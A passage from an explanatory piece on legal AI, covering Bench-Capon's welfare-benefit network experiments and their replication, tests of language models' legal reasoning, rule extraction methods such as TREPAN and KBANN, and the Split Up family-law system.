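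The network with three hidden layers responded to age and sex, but it began approving people at far too young an age, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on the ordinary test. When Bench-Capon varied the distance for in-patients and out-patients, the output of all three networks stayed near 1. They had reached about 99% accuracy while treating every claimant as if they met the distance condition, and two of the networks did the same with the age condition.

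### How four conditions are enough for 99%

Suppose a network checks only whether the claimant is the patient's spouse and assumes the rest. It correctly refuses the 200 cases designed to fail that condition. In the other 1,000 failing cases, marital status is random, so about half fail the spouse condition by accident and the network refuses another 500. It gets 700 of the 1,200 right for knowing one condition. Bench-Capon extended this calculation, assuming that a random value fails any condition half the time:

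| Conditions known | Failing cases correctly refused | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 + 500 = 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 600 + 300 + 150 + 75 = 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175 | 99.0% |

In the last row, 800 cases are designed to fail one of the four conditions the network applies. Each of those conditions also rules out half of whatever remains of the other 400 failing cases, so 25 are wrongly accepted. In general, a network that applies *k* conditions wrongly accepts (6 − *k*) × 200 / 2^*k* cases. Every qualifying claimant still gets the right answer, because ignoring a condition can't cause a refusal. The total is 2,375 correct answers out of 2,400, or 98.96% (Bench-Capon rounds down to 98.95%), which is almost exactly what the three networks scored.

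If this explanation is right, the networks should do badly on claimants who fail only one condition, since nothing else about them would lead to a refusal. Bench-Capon generated a test set of such claimants, and the networks' accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%.

### Retraining on single failures

New networks then learned from 1,200 qualifying cases and 1,200 that each failed exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two reached 97.91% and 98.08% on the single-failure test, and their responses to age and distance were much closer to the law. Women now qualified from about 45 and men from about 50, both 15 years too early but with the correct gap between them. Distance now had opposite effects for in-patients and out-patients, as it should, although out-patients qualified from about 40 miles instead of 50.

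The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the ordinary test both before and after the retraining, even though it gave the benefit to claimants of any age before and had a rough version of the age rule after. Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

Inspecting the network helped little either. The raw weights made sex seem no more important than some of the irrelevant inputs, and an attempt to derive rules from the network failed where inputs mattered in combination. Bench-Capon found the effect of sex only because he knew that it should change the pension age and tested for that.

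### The 2021 replication

Perhaps the networks of 1993 were too crude, or 2,400 cases too few. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern training software and up to 50,000 cases, generating new data and retraining 50 times to average out luck. They also turned Bench-Capon's probes into scored tests. Each consisted of 40,000 claimants who met five conditions, so that the right answer depended only on the sixth. These are the average scores for networks with one hidden layer:

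| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex only | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, random failures | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400, single failures | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000, random failures | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000, single failures | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

With 2,400 random failures, the network did no better on distance than a coin toss. The larger file raised the scores on the dedicated age and distance tests to between 60% and 67% across the three network designs. At least for age, this is less of an improvement than it seems, because 57.5% of the claimants in that test are too young and a program that refused everyone would get that score.

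The 99.80% on the ordinary test is also easy to explain, because a network that ignored age and distance could score 99.8%. Bench-Capon cautiously assumed that random values fail each condition half the time, but two of the conditions fail more often. Five random contribution years include at least four paid ones in only 6 of 32 combinations, and the replication drew capital evenly from £0 to £10,000, so only about three claimants in ten were under the limit. A case designed to fail on age or distance therefore meets the other four conditions with a probability of about 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10 × 6/32, or 1.4%. The network would wrongly accept about 6 of 400 such cases instead of 25, which leaves almost no errors for further training to correct.

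The choice of cases mattered more than their number. A network trained on 2,400 single failures did far better on both dedicated tests than one trained on 50,000 random failures, even though its ordinary accuracy was nearly four points lower. A developer choosing between them by ordinary accuracy would have picked the network that had learned the law less well.

The networks could learn the two difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit's conditions to age and distance and removed the irrelevant inputs, networks of the same kind scored about 98% or more on both. Removing the irrelevant inputs may have helped. But with only two conditions, a network that ignored one would wrongly approve about a quarter of the failing cases and lose 12.5 points of accuracy, so training had many more errors to correct.

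Other learning methods have had similar trouble with this benefit. Steging and colleagues describe a program that learned a highly accurate set of rules that omitted contributions, and another that had difficulty learning the distance condition even after researchers had sorted the ages into sensible bands and removed the irrelevant inputs. The most successful rule learner found nearly the right rules, with a slightly inaccurate distance, after an expert explained why six cases had come out wrong.

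Feature attribution reveals only some of these errors. A follow-up paper, *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, applied SHAP and LIME to the replication networks. For the network trained on 2,400 random failures, SHAP's list of the 20 most influential inputs left out sex and patient type, and distance ranked no higher than the irrelevant inputs. Anyone who knew the rules would have noticed the problem. For the network trained on 50,000, however, patient type and distance both ranked high, although it got only 64% of the distance cases right. The network used both facts but combined them wrongly, which neither method can show.

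### Dutch tort law

The second test used real law. Under the Dutch Civil Code, a person who commits an unlawful act must repair the resulting damage if the act can be imputed to them. An act can be imputed to a person if they were at fault, or if the law or common opinion makes them answerable for its cause. The violated rule must also be meant to prevent that kind of damage. Steging and colleagues expressed this as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine into 1,024 cases, and there is a duty to repair the damage in 112 of them.

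Networks trained on 5,000 cases were almost perfect on every test. But the researchers observed that someone who has every possible case could look up the answer. The more realistic version used 500 training cases, half with a duty to pay and half without, which covered about 35% of the possible combinations. Networks trained on these cases still got 98% to 99% right on the ordinary test.

The dedicated test for imputability has 128 cases, all of which meet the other conditions. The act is imputable in 112 of them, so only the other 16 test whether a network has learned the condition. A program that always answered "yes" would score 87.5%. The three networks scored 91.22%, 94.38% and 91.45%, which is only about 4 to 7 points higher.

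Steging and colleagues report that all the errors of the network with three hidden layers were in those 16 cases. Its accuracy was 91.45%, so it got about 11 of them wrong. They also report that its average output for these cases was 0.875, which they take to mean that it got 87.5% of them wrong, or 14. The two counts differ, but by either one the network would make most of the people in these cases pay for damage that the law does not impute to them. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks "largely ignored" imputability. That seems too strong for the network with two hidden layers, which had an accuracy of 94.38% and so made only about 7 errors in all.

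The cause is probably the same as in the welfare benefit. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to pay, only 16 fail on imputability alone. The smaller training file has 250 cases without a duty to pay, and four or five of them would be of this kind, so a network could ignore the condition with little loss of accuracy. Lawful acts that meet every other condition are more common, at 56 of the 912, and the networks handled them better. On the test for unlawfulness, the networks scored between 92.8% and 95.7%, where always answering "yes" would score 66.7%.

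### Testing a rationale in three steps

Steging and colleagues generalised these experiments into a method for testing any trained system, regardless of its internal design. The tester first measures ordinary accuracy and continues only if it is high enough to make the system worth examining. An expert in the field then helps to design a set of cases for each condition, so that a system can do well on the set only if it has learned that condition. The tester runs the system on these cases and compares its answers with the correct ones, much as programmers use unit tests to check one component of a program at a time. If the system fails, the developer can add training cases like the ones it got wrong.

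The second step requires somebody who already knows the conditions. In the pension example, this is easy for age but very hard for "good cause for a late claim", which is where a developer would have wanted a network. The remedy requires the same knowledge, since nobody can collect cases that fail exactly one condition without knowing the conditions. Bench-Capon saw that this brings back much of the work that networks were supposed to avoid. In his view, the process starts to resemble building a rule-based system, where people propose, test and refine rules.

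Testers can use even partial knowledge of the legal conditions to check a network. A tribunal that can't define good cause may still be certain that a claimant's surname is irrelevant, or that someone in a coma could not have filled in a form. A network that fails test cases built around either point has a faulty rationale, but one that passes may still have missed a condition that nobody thought to test.

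### Whether real claims look like the invented ones

All these cases were generated by computer programs. Hunter, who praised Bench-Capon's method, objected in 1999 that the training and test cases came from rules, so the networks were imitating law already written down. The objection is partly fair, because the invented benefit has no judges who disagree and no precedents that change the law. Bench-Capon admitted that the benefit only looks open-textured to someone who doesn't know its conditions, though he got much the same results after blurring the sharp thresholds. But real archives are harder to learn from in most respects. The networks missed conditions even though Bench-Capon's file contained every relevant fact and no mistaken decisions.

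The way the invented claimants fail is more open to doubt. Steging and colleagues counted about four failed conditions per refused claimant in the random files. Bench-Capon thought real claimants would fail only one or two, often narrowly, because people tend to apply only if they have some chance. A file of their claims would then resemble the single-failure set, from which networks learn a better rationale. He considered the argument inconclusive because it assumes that claimants roughly understand the conditions.

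In their study of SHAP and LIME, Steging and colleagues took the opposite view and called the random files the most realistic, because the program controls less about them. That isn't very convincing, because real people don't apply for benefits at random. In a later paper with Bench-Capon, Steging and colleagues accepted that the random distribution may not be realistic.

In Bench-Capon's example, hardly anyone would claim for visiting a spouse if the patient were not their spouse. A file of real claims might therefore contain almost no refusals on that ground, and a network could ignore the condition without losing accuracy, much as the tort networks could ignore imputability. For some conditions, the file may contain many claims that fail on that condition alone, and for others almost none. A developer who doesn't know the conditions can't tell which ones the file leaves out.

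Real judgments provide some evidence too. In the employment tribunal study, Watson and colleagues also removed the 200 giveaway phrases from the test texts alone. The model trained on the full text had given some of its largest weights to these phrases, and its score fell from 62.3 to 60.9. It had therefore relied on them, although it could have done almost as well without them. The effect is small, but the researchers could find it without a full list of the conditions for winning a claim. They only had to recognise that a phrase like "claimant failed to" reports a result.

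### Similar tests on language models

Researchers have also begun to test language models with generated cases. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) describes a program that generates puzzles about witnesses. Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, Charlie says that Bob is lying, and so on. The model must believe each witness unless a believable witness says that they are lying. In a single chain, the first witness is therefore believable only if the number of witnesses is odd.

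GPT-4o solved 72% of the chains of up to 25 witnesses. It did well on odd numbers of witnesses and badly on even numbers from four upwards, because it tended to treat the first witness as truthful whatever the later ones said. A test with only odd chains would have made it look competent. Newer models have long since replaced it, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 of the chains it received. On 262 harder puzzles, in which several chains could bear on the first witness, o1-preview scored 91.6%. As with imputability, the balance of the answers matters. The published scores imply that only 12 of these puzzles had the answer "yes", so always answering "no" would have scored about 95%.

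Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with real cases. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, they asked GPT-5.4 to decide recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and write out its reasoning. It was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the instructions, but always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. Law students rated how fully the reasoning covered each step of the Court's test. The average rating, out of 5, was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. The 22 cases are too few to rule out a modest link between correct predictions and higher ratings, but the results don't support using accuracy as a measure of reasoning.

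In one case, Turkish prison authorities had restricted printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted the restriction because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 followed the required steps but missed this practical point.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) also changed one thing at a time, as Bench-Capon did with age. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, they kept the facts fixed and replaced the statute or precedent behind a verdict with an unrelated one. When asked to justify a verdict, the seven models they tested named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Swapping the authority changed the verdict much less often, at rates of 0% to 21.7% on one set of American cases and 30% to 76.7% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. These figures need some care, because a model that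 has learned the law might be right to keep its verdict when given the wrong statute.

Changing a fact avoids that difficulty. *PROSE* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the facts of a criminal case so that the accused is innocent, altering only one element of the offence. The new version must describe the same events with no new people or places, and it can't rely on a separate defence such as self-defence or mental disorder. If the accused committed the offence several times, the change must cover every occasion, since any one of them would be enough to convict. The resulting pairs are close to Bench-Capon's single-failure cases, but they use ordinary prose instead of 64 numbers. The instructions must also include the legal doctrine for each charge, so somebody has to know the elements of the offence before the test can begin.

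## Extracting rules from a trained network

Bench-Capon could see what his networks had missed because he had written the benefit's conditions himself. A developer who doesn't know the conditions needs a way to extract them from the network. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to do this by turning trained networks into if-then rules, which people can read and an inference engine can run. Others have built networks from written rules so that training can correct the rules. In *Hybrid Neural Systems*, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre call both kinds "transformational" hybrids because they translate knowledge between rules and networks.

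Some rule extraction methods use the network's weights, and others use only its behaviour. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) gives the usual names, "decompositional" for the first kind and "pedagogical" for the second.

### Reading rules off the weights

A single unit is enough to show how weights can become rules. *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability*, by Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas, describes one that diagnoses an invented disease, supercilliosis, from three symptoms. Hair loss and swollen feet each have a weight of 3.6, and red ears have a weight of −0.8. Each input is +1 if the patient has the symptom and −1 if not. The unit adds up the weighted inputs, subtracts 0.4 and makes the diagnosis if the result is above zero.

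The method looks for the smallest sets of conditions that guarantee the diagnosis whatever the other inputs are. For each set, it therefore assumes the least favourable values for everything else:

| Conditions that hold | Lowest possible total | Enough for the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Hair loss | −0.4 + 3.6 − 3.6 − 0.8 = −1.2 | No |
| Swollen feet | −0.4 + 3.6 − 3.6 − 0.8 = −1.2 | No |
| Ears not red | −0.4 + 0.8 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −6.8 | No |
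| Hair loss and swollen feet | −0.4 + 3.6 + 3.6 − 0.8 = 6.0 | Yes |
| Hair loss and ears not red | −0.4 + 3.6 + 0.8 − 3.6 = 0.4 | Yes |
| Swollen feet and ears not red | −0.4 + 3.6 + 0.8 − 3.6 = 0.4 | Yes |

The three rules in the bottom half of the table give the same answer as the unit for all eight possible patients. They can be combined into a single rule that makes the diagnosis if at least two of the three conditions hold. As with Hunter's bail unit, the weights alone would be misleading, because red ears matter just as much as the other two conditions, though their weight is less than a quarter of either of the others.

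*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) calls this kind of search SUBSET. In a larger network, SUBSET produces rules for each hidden unit, and the conclusions of those rules become conditions in the rules for the next layer. This requires every hidden unit to be either nearly on or nearly off, because a rule cannot use a condition that is 0.6 true.

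The number of rules grows very quickly. A unit that fires when any 5 of 10 equally weighted inputs are on needs 252 separate rules. Towell and Shavlik mention an earlier project on medical diagnosis in which the researchers allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs.

Their own method, MofN, looks directly for rules of the form "at least *M* of these *N* conditions". *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) illustrates it with a unit that has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a threshold of 11. Three inputs have heavy weights of about 6, and four have light weights of about 1. MofN groups similar weights and replaces each with its group's average, 6.1 or 1.1. With one heavy input on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the threshold. With two on, it is at least 12.2.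 The four light inputs never change the result, so MofN drops them and writes the rule "at least two of the three heavy inputs".

In real networks, averaging the weights and dropping groups of inputs can change some of the answers. MofN retrains the thresholds to limit these changes, but the resulting rules only approximate the original network.

### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

TREPAN, a method from the mid-1990s, fits a decision tree to a trained network's answers without using the weights. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treat the network as an oracle, meaning they can put any case to it and get an answer. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each reply leads to another question or to a conclusion.

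To build a tree for the late-claim network, TREPAN would go through these steps:

1. Run the recorded claims through the network and replace each tribunal's decision with the network's answer.
2. Find the fact that best separates the accepted claims from the refused ones, and try to improve on it with an "at least *m* of *n*" question.
3. For each branch, such as hospital patients who received no letter, invent more claims that fit the branch and get the network's answers to them.
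4. Choose which branch to extend next, and repeat.
5. Stop extending a branch when nearly all its claims get the same answer, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

In an ordinary decision tree, each question divides the records further, until the last questions are based on only a few cases. TREPAN adds invented claims so that each question is based on at least 1,000 cases. However, it draws each fact in a claim separately, according to how common that fact is, so it can invent claimants who could not exist. The tree may then include questions that apply only to them.

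The choice in step 4 depends on fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the extracted tree or rule set gives the same answer as the network. TREPAN extends the branch with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch. If 40% of claims reach a branch with 90% fidelity, the value is 0.04. If 10% reach a branch with 50% fidelity, the value is 0.05, so TREPAN extends that one first, because it accounts for more of the disagreements.

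Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems. Its trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the records on all four, though the difference on one could have been due to chance. For finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, TREPAN's trees used 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for a standard tree-learning program.

### Writing rules into a network

KBANN, short for Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, starts from written rules. In the pension example, rule 1 would become a unit with two inputs, "pension age reached" and "full contribution record". If each has a weight of 4 and the threshold is 6, the unit fires only when both conditions hold. A threshold of 2 would turn the "and" into an "or". "Full contribution record" would be a hidden unit, built from rule 3. KBANN then adds links with weights near zero from facts the rules don't mention, and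 trains the whole network on decided cases. Training can strengthen those links if the rules left out something relevant, or weaken a condition that the cases don't support.

Shavlik reports a test on promoters, the places in DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The researchers had 106 sequences, half of them promoters, and a set of rules from the biological literature. The rules required such exact matches that they recognised none of the promoters. The researchers trained each program on 105 sequences and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every sequence. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network made 8, and a decision-tree program made 19. The difference between KBANN and the ordinary network is small for so few sequences, but Shavlik describes a similar advantage in three other fields when examples were scarce. Where the researchers could collect enough examples, ordinary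 networks matched KBANN.

The rules didn't have to be very good for KBANN to beat an ordinary network. It kept its advantage until the researchers had added about 50% more conditions, all of them spurious. Missing conditions did more harm, and KBANN lost its advantage once they had deleted about a quarter of the original ones. This is a drawback in fields like law, where the usual difficulty is that nobody has managed to write down all the conditions.

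After training, the developer can extract the corrected rules. Towell and Shavlik used the MofN method to reduce a promoter network with about 3,000 links to nine rules, where the SUBSET method typically produced more than 300. They admit that the nine are "somewhat murky", since several add up weighted matches. The rules left out the original conditions about the twist of the DNA helix. One other rule-correcting program also dropped these conditions and another seldom used them, so Towell and Shavlik concluded that the conditions matter less than the biological hypothesis behind them suggests.

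The extracted rules are readable partly because the hidden units keep their original names. But training may change what a unit responds to, so a rule that mentions the unit "full contribution record" could be misleading. Towell and Shavlik found that the units' meanings usually stayed stable in their networks, though they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

### Rules for one case at a time

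An older expert system called MACIE could justify its conclusions with if-then rules without trying to describe the whole network. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, used a grid of trained weights as its knowledge base, which contained no such rules. MACIE could also ask the user for missing facts.

Gallant gives a small example with three possible conclusions, here called A, B and C. A true fact counts as +1 and a false one as −1, and the conclusion with the highest total wins. So far the user has said only that fact 2 is true:

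| Conclusion | Constant | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

C is 7 ahead of B. The weights for B and C differ by 1 on each of facts 1 and 3, so the unknown facts can close the gap by at most 2, and MACIE rules out B. C is also 3 ahead of A, but fact 3 can shift that gap by 9, so MACIE asks about fact 3. If fact 3 is true, A leads C by 6. Fact 1 can change that lead by only 1, so MACIE can conclude A without asking about it. The rule "if facts 2 and 3 are true, then A" therefore holds for every case the network could receive.

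A rule like this accurately explains one decision, but it doesn't describe the network as a whole. If the weights reflect an irrelevant pattern in the training cases, the rule will too.

Gallant tested the approach on an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges. The system had to identify one of eight faults or report that everything was working, and it was right about 81% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the most frequent answer. It could diagnose a hydrogen problem even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, if the other gauges fitted the pattern. An engineer writing rules by hand might well have made that diagnosis depend on the hydrogen gauges.

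Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas later gave each rule its own small set of weights and called the result a neurule. The supercilliosis unit is an example. Their engine stops evaluating a neurule as soon as the remaining inputs can't change its result, and its explanations omit conditions that weren't needed. For a patient with hair loss, normal ears and no swelling, the explanation is "hair loss is true, red ears is false". Their engine required fewer questions than Gallant's, with 202 instead of 231 in 56 test cases about the invented diseases, and 79 instead of 101 in 24 cases about fitting contact lenses. A single neurule can't represent a combination like the two addresses in the late-claim example, so the developer must train several with the same conclusion. The test problems were very small, and the tests measured efficiency but not whether the explanations helped anyone.

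### Fidelity, accuracy and length

People easily confuse fidelity with accuracy. Suppose a network decides 100 claims and gets 90 right, and a rule set extracted from it also gets 90 right. If both are wrong about the same ten claims, the fidelity is 100%. If they are wrong about different claims, they disagree on 20 and the fidelity is 80%. In general, if the network's accuracy is *a* and the rules' is *b*, the fidelity can range from *a* + *b* − 1 to 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

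The averages for TREPAN's trees show how the measures come apart:

| Problem | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity | Questions in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees for heart disease were the least accurate but among the most faithful. Those for promoters were the shortest and the least faithful, and they classified the DNA correctly slightly more often than they agreed with the network. They might be good enough for a biologist, but not for someone trying to find out what the network had learned.

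Extracted rules can also disagree with the network most often in the cases it gets wrong. On another DNA problem, Towell and Shavlik's MofN rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples. They agreed on 95% of those the network got right, but only 31% of those it got wrong. On the promoter problem, they agreed on 10% of the examples the network got wrong. Extracted rules would therefore be least likely to explain the network's answer to a claimant it had wrongly refused, who has the greatest need for an explanation.

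Even at 95% fidelity, the rules give a different answer from the network in one decision in twenty, and so explain that decision wrongly. For an office that decides 10,000 claims a year, that is 500 people, and the rules don't show which ones. If the office still has the network, it can compare the two answers and withhold the explanation when they differ. But the answers can match for different reasons. A hospital patient who received no letter would win under either the rule "was in hospital" or the rule "got no letter", so a matching answer doesn't show which rule the network resembles.

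Fidelity also depends on the test cases. Bench-Capon's network with one hidden layer agreed with the benefit's true conditions on 99.25% of ordinary claims. An extraction method that returned exactly those conditions would have had 99.25% fidelity on those claims, even though its rules included age and distance limits that the network did not apply. On claimants who failed a single condition, the same rules would have agreed with the network only 72.25% of the time. A faithful rule set would have left out age and distance and so misstated the law, but anyone who knew the statute would have seen at once what the network had missed.

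### Bench-Capon's inverted network

Bench-Capon also tried to recover the conditions without using his knowledge of them. He turned the network around, so that the outcome became the input and the 64 facts became the outputs, and trained it on the cases in this form. If a fact had nothing to do with the outcome, its output should have been about 0.5. These were the main results, with every fact on a scale from 0 to 1:

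| Fact | Output |
|---|---|
| Is the patient's spouse | 0.995 |
| Absent from the UK | 0.016 |
| Paid contributions (five separate years) | 0.797 to 0.920 |
| Capital | 0.118 |
| Age | 0.779 |
| Two irrelevant facts | 0.776 and 0.720 |
| Sex (male = 1) | 0.354 |
| Distance | 0.56 |
| In-patient | 0.409 |

The method found most of the facts that matter individually, although two irrelevant ones ranked above sex. It missed distance and patient type, probably because the outputs of a network trained this way tend towards the average value of each fact among people who qualify, as described earlier. All of these people are spouses, so the output for that fact is close to 1. But they include in-patients who live near the hospital and out-patients who live far away, so their average distance is somewhere in the middle, as it would be for an irrelevant fact.

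The list also doesn't show how the facts affect the decision. An output of 0.779 for age doesn't reveal a threshold of 60 or 65, and nothing in the list connects age with sex. The inverted network learned from the case file, so it describes the file better than it describes the original network. Bench-Capon concluded that a network might help test and refine a hypothesis about the rules, but was less useful for forming one.

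A TREPAN tree could express the distance condition by testing whether the patient is an in-patient and then testing the distance. But TREPAN might not find those tests, because it starts each search with the single fact that best separates the cases, and neither of these facts separates them until the tree has tested the other.

### Rule extraction in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods can produce short rule sets for small networks. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on three medical datasets. They then generated random rule sets and, over 200 generations, combined and altered those that best matched the network's answers. One network learned to diagnose breast cancer from patients whose measurements were all in the normal range for the data. It diagnosed every such test patient correctly, so the rules' 94.7% accuracy on these patients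 was also their fidelity to the network.

For patients with extreme measurements, the rules were right 90.9% of the time and the network 75.9%, so the two must have disagreed about at least 15% of these patients. When Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded short rule sets, the average number of conditions fell from 38.6 to 1.5. The rules' accuracy stayed at 94.7% for ordinary patients and rose to 92.5% for extreme ones, so the rules and the network must have disagreed about at least 16.6% of the extreme patients.

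Kodavanti and colleagues count the rules' higher accuracy as a success, and for diagnosing patients it is. But for extreme patients, the rules became worse explanations of the network as their diagnoses improved. A hospital with these results could reasonably replace the network with the rules, but it would then have a readable model and no longer need the network explained.

Some researchers still infer fidelity from accuracy. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports networks that were 95.1% to 96.3% accurate and extracted rules that were 92.6% to 94% accurate, and infers high fidelity because the figures are close. For the best pair, 96.3% and 94%, the fidelity could be between 90.3% and 97.7%. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extraction after training always leaves some gap, and proposes networks whose units correspond to logical formulas, so that the formulas can be read exactly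 from a suitable network.

Extracting rules from language models is much harder. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. They split the output of each of its attention heads, which combine information from different words in a text, into features that respond to particular patterns. For example, one feature responds to "then" when "If" came earlier. About 100 simple rules of this kind were enough to describe most features well, but the fit was worse in the later layers.

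Some features needed other kinds of rule. One responded to the end of a web address unless the word "twitter" appeared, and another responded more strongly the more often "games" had occurred. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared only the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all. Even where the rules fit, a hundred of them describe one feature of one attention head, and the model's answer to a question about a late claim would depend on a great many features.

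## Split Up: rules, small networks and argument templates

Split Up was an Australian program that predicted how a judge would divide a divorcing couple's property. Family-law experts first listed the relevant facts and grouped them into small questions, whereas rule extraction tries to recover the conditions behind a network's answers after it has been trained. Where the experts couldn't say how to combine the facts, a small neural network learned how from past judgments. The program then explained each prediction with reasons that people had written in advance.

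The project began in November 1991, when Tony Graham, a Family Court judge in Melbourne, asked researchers to build a program for the property provisions of the Family Law Act 1975. Zeleznikow and Stranieri (1997) recall in *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system* that they were reluctant because they thought the Act left too much to judges' discretion. Their first version, in 1992, used only rules. It gave "reasonably accurate answers" but took no account of that discretion.

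### What the judge decides

The judge first works out which assets the court can distribute, known as the common pool, then decides what percentage of the pool each spouse should receive, and finally makes an order that carries this out. Split Up covered the first two steps.

No statute sets out the reasoning for the common pool, but an experienced lawyer can describe it. The researchers interviewed Renata Alexander, who had worked for the Legal Aid Commission of Victoria for more than twenty years. Turning the transcripts into if-then rules was slow, so they asked Alexander to draw her conversation with an imaginary client as a set of graphs. She drew 51 graphs with 230 nodes in thirteen one-hour sessions, and the graphs became the rules for this part of the program.

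The percentage is much harder to put into rules, because the Act lists factors but leaves the judge to decide how much weight each one gets. Under section 79(4), the judge must consider what each spouse contributed to the marriage, including work in the home. Section 75(2) covers what each will need afterwards, given such things as their health, their chances of finding work and the children in their care. Precedents also make the couple's wealth relevant.

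### Deciding which tasks to learn

To decide where to use networks, Stranieri and Zeleznikow classified each task by two properties. A task is bounded if experts can list all the relevant factors in advance. It is open-textured if they can't define the factors precisely or state how the factors lead to an answer, and otherwise it is well defined. Learning suits tasks that are both bounded and open-textured:

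| | Well defined | Open-textured |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Write rules (common pool) | Train networks on past cases (percentage split) |
| Unbounded | Don't train networks | Don't train networks (child custody) |

The first property matters because a network can only weigh the facts it receives. If judges respond to an unrecorded fact, the network will either miss its effect or attribute it to another fact. The Act makes the child's welfare the paramount consideration in custody cases, but neither Parliament nor the courts have clearly defined what that includes. The researchers therefore left custody out.

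Whether a task is bounded depends on what the experts believe at the time. When Split Up's experts drew up their list of factors in 1994, they thought it omitted few useful ones. Lawyers were then trying, mostly without success, to persuade judges to award more property to victims of domestic violence. A few judges accepted the argument, and higher courts later confirmed it. In *Argumentation structures that integrate dialectical and non-dialectical reasoning*, Stranieri, Zeleznikow and Yearwood present adding domestic violence to the program as easy, because the developer only has to alter one part. However, they report that some judges counted violence under past contributions and others under future needs, so it was unclear which part to alter. A network in that part would also need new judgments to learn from, since the old ones can't show how much weight later judges give to violence.

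Zeleznikow later described a third property, the number of possible outcomes. Split Up had 13 possible percentages, while an Australian refugee tribunal either grants refugee status or refuses it. A slightly wrong property prediction leaves a spouse a few percentage points short, but a wrong refusal could send a refugee back to be killed.

### Commonplace and landmark cases

The researchers also had to choose which judgments to learn from. A landmark case changes the law or settles how to read it, and later courts cite it. Commonplace cases apply existing law to ordinary facts. Law reports don't publish them, and each has almost no influence alone, but many together show how judges usually use their discretion.

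Split Up's networks learned from commonplace cases. In a training file, a landmark case would have no more influence than any other case, even if every judge had to follow it. It might also contradict older cases in the file, because it had changed the law they applied. Landmark cases were more useful in the explanations, where Split Up could cite them as authority.

Family law has an unusually good supply of commonplace cases. Zeleznikow and Stranieri put the number of Australian divorces at about 100,000 a year, of which 5,000 led to litigation and 1,000 to a judgment. They say that in most other civil fields, fewer than twenty cases a year reached a judgment. But only about 1% of divorces ended in a judgment, and couples who settle may differ from couples who don't. Twelve family lawyers were supplying negotiated settlements so the researchers could check for such a difference.

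### From 400 files to 103 judgments

The researchers had access to about 400 unreported cases at the Family Court's Melbourne registry. Many of these also involved custody, and only 103 were solely about property. Leaving out the others made the sample cleaner but less typical, because the experts had said that disputes about children strongly influence how judges divide property.

Three people read the judgments and recorded the values of 94 variables. The 1997 paper mentions two readers and 99 factors, probably because the project was still changing. Sometimes more than one reader coded the same case to check consistency, and the readers discussed unclear variables until they agreed. Zeleznikow describes these checks as informal, so it is hard to know how reliable the data were. The readers also depended on the judges' own accounts of the facts, which may already have been slanted towards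 the outcome.

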